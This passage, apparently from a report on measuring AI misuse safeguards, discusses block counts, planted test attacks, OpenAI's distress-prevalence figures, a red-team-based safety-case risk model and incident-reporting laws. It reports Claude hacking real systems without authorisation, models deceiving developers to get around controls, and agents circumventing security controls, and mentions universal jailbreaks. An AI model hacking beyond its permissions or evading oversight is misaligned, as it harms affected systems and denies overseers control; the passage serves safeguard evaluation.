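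The counts at each stage are worth keeping separate. If a filter blocks and logs 190 attacks but only 20 reach a reviewer, the review process has a fault that the block rate does not show. The company also has to label its planted requests and subtract them from the published total, or it will report its own tests as attacks by users.

Planted cases have all the weaknesses of a fixed test set when used to measure recall, because the company can plant only attacks it knows about. They are much better for checking coverage, meaning whether the filter runs in every channel, and even old attacks work for this. If a filter fails to stop last year's best-known jailbreak in one channel, it probably isn't switched on there.

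A company can test a search by checking whether it finds incidents the company already knows about. After finding that its first scan for Claude's unauthorised hacking had missed an incident, Anthropic ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

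Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a search that recognises only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because all four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, with the same misconfiguration, so a search that recognises one will very likely recognise the rest. The result is little evidence of whether the search would recognise other kinds of incidents.

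### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of mental-health crisis, which are common enough to measure, occur in live traffic. The last two columns show how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave poor responses than the August 2025 version did. OpenAI estimated the drop in poor responses in live traffic, and the drop in the automated tests follows from the scores it published.

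| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in poor responses, live traffic | Fall in failures, automated tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites Wired's figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Wired added the second and third rows together to get about 2.4 million. OpenAI says some users show more than one kind of sign, so that total probably counts some people twice.

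OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures significantly. It also has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. If the 0.07% came from a detector that recognised 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true share at about 0.025%. If the detector had no false positives but missed half the cases, the true share would be 0.14%. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer.

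Even the clinicians who judged the model's responses often disagreed. OpenAI reports 71% to 77% agreement among them on whether a response was desirable. That is respectable for a difficult judgement, but it means a small change in the rate of poor responses could easily come from a change of raters.

OpenAI's estimates also measure how often people show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT harms them. To estimate harm, a reader would need the share of these conversations in which the model responds badly, but OpenAI gives only the percentage by which that share fell. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

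In May 2026, OpenAI described new "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. Audits can miss these risks too, because a reviewer who reads one sampled conversation may see nothing wrong with it, even if the same user's earlier conversations would have been alarming. If OpenAI begins to use this wider context in its measurements, the estimated prevalence may rise without any change in its users. The company says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

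### From misses to expected harm

An estimate of how many attacks a filter misses does not show how much damage they do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate that damage without using counts of blocked requests. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

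The developer first asks experts for a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Paid testers then try to get those answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many each tester obtains over time. When a tester would have been banned, the developer adds time to their score instead, so that the test can continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

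The next step converts this effort into a chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers and could use *Q* of them a week from an unprotected assistant. Without safeguards, that takes *r/Q* weeks. With them, it takes *r/Q + E(r)* weeks, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success at the end is the same, but fewer attackers will persist that long. The yearly risk is then:

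*risk = a × D × average chance of success*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The average is over how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds.

As an invented example, suppose there are 50 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. An attacker needs ten weeks of answers, and one who gets them all has a 5% chance of success. One attacker in five would persist for ten weeks, so an unprotected assistant leads to half a success a year. If the safeguards add 30 weeks and only 2% of attackers would persist for all 40, that drops to one success in 20 years. With one success a century expected if the assistant didn't exist, it adds about $40 million a year in expected damage. Changing one input at a time shows how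 fragile this is:

| Change to the example | Added risk per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $40 million |
| 5% of attackers persist for 40 weeks, instead of 2% | $115 million |
| 500 attempts a year, instead of 50 (with or without the assistant) | $400 million |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and evasion takes no time | $490 million |

The number of attempts is probably the weakest input. Testers can't supply it, and counts of bans and blocks don't separate serious attackers from everyone else, so Clymer and colleagues take it from a survey of experts. Any error in it carries over directly to the final estimate. They also assume the number is fixed, although more people might try if the assistant is capable. How long attackers persist is almost as hard to know, and the estimate depends on the few most determined ones.

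The time needed to bypass a filter is easier to measure, but it can drop suddenly. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having testers keep working after release and requiring the developer to respond within a month. In their simulation, the risk crosses the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves time to react. However, the month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. If a failure went unnoticed for eleven months, as Anthropic's did, the risk would cross that level long before the month began.

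That failure also bears on the argument's claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The example's evidence for this claim is the developer's own commitments and the view that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But at Anthropic, a setting inside the company caused the failure. The safety case would be stronger if it cited regular planted attacks in every channel.

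Clymer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. The calculation works best for harms that take weeks of help, like the biological scenarios OpenAI worries about. They say it is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious damage. The model includes only novice attackers, so it doesn't cover state-sponsored groups like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report acknowledges that the effectiveness of safeguards may change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so any result can go out of date.

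The model is still useful because a company that fills it in has to write down how many attackers it expects and how much effort it thinks will stop them, which it doesn't have to do to report a block count. Other people can then dispute those numbers.

### Incident reports

Reports of actual incidents come closest to measuring harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

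These laws define incidents narrowly. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; deaths or injuries after someone tampers with or steals a model, or after its developer loses control of it; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A filter that misses 2,000 requests for help with fraud has probably not caused an incident in this sense. Reports should therefore be very rare, which makes their number hard to interpret. A company with no incidents in a year could still have a true average as high as three a year.

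The deadlines also start only when someone discovers the incident. One of the incidents in which Claude hacked real systems dated from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. A company could meet both deadlines and still report a seven-month-old incident. Reports should give the date an incident began as well as the date of discovery, because the time between the two roughly measures how well the company's monitoring works.

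Some incidents also go undisclosed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, and that researchers then said OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. Reports from victims, hospitals and police may be the most useful source of outcome data, since they don't depend on the company finding its own mistakes. But the harm they report is difficult to link to a particular AI system, and attackers have good reason to hide the connection.

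### What to publish next to a block count

A block count on its own can't be separated into the base rate, recall and false-positive rate. Three further figures are enough to do it: total traffic, the precision of the blocks and an estimate of the misses. Two more cover the traffic that the audit doesn't reach and the harms too rare for it to find. The numbers here continue the example of the random audit, with the last two rows added for illustration:

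| Figure to publish | Example | What a reader can work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks and total traffic, in the same unit | 5,000 of 10,005,000 conversations | The filter blocked 0.05% of traffic |
| Precision, from a random sample of blocks | 60% | About 3,000 blocks were right and 2,000 were wrong |
| Misses, from a random audit of allowed traffic | 2 in 10,000, or about 2,000 in all (240 to 7,200) | Recall was about 60% (29% to 93%), and the false-positive rate about 0.02% |
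| Planted attacks that the filter blocked and logged, by channel | Website 190 of 200, contractor platform 0 of 200 | The filter wasn't running on one platform |
| Expert time to a bypass, for the most serious harms | 40 hours for the fastest tester, 1,500 hours in all | How much skilled effort an attack takes, even if audits find no cases |

The company should also note any change in its rules, thresholds or units since the previous period, or readers will mistake its effect for a trend. The first three rows are the most useful for a common harm such as fraud, but the last two matter more for biological weapons, because the audit will almost certainly find nothing.

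Publishing the overall miss rate wouldn't help attackers much, because it doesn't reveal which requests got through. Companies may have a stronger objection to publishing the figures for each channel, which are more sensitive. If a filter catches nothing in one channel, the company should repair it before publishing that figure.
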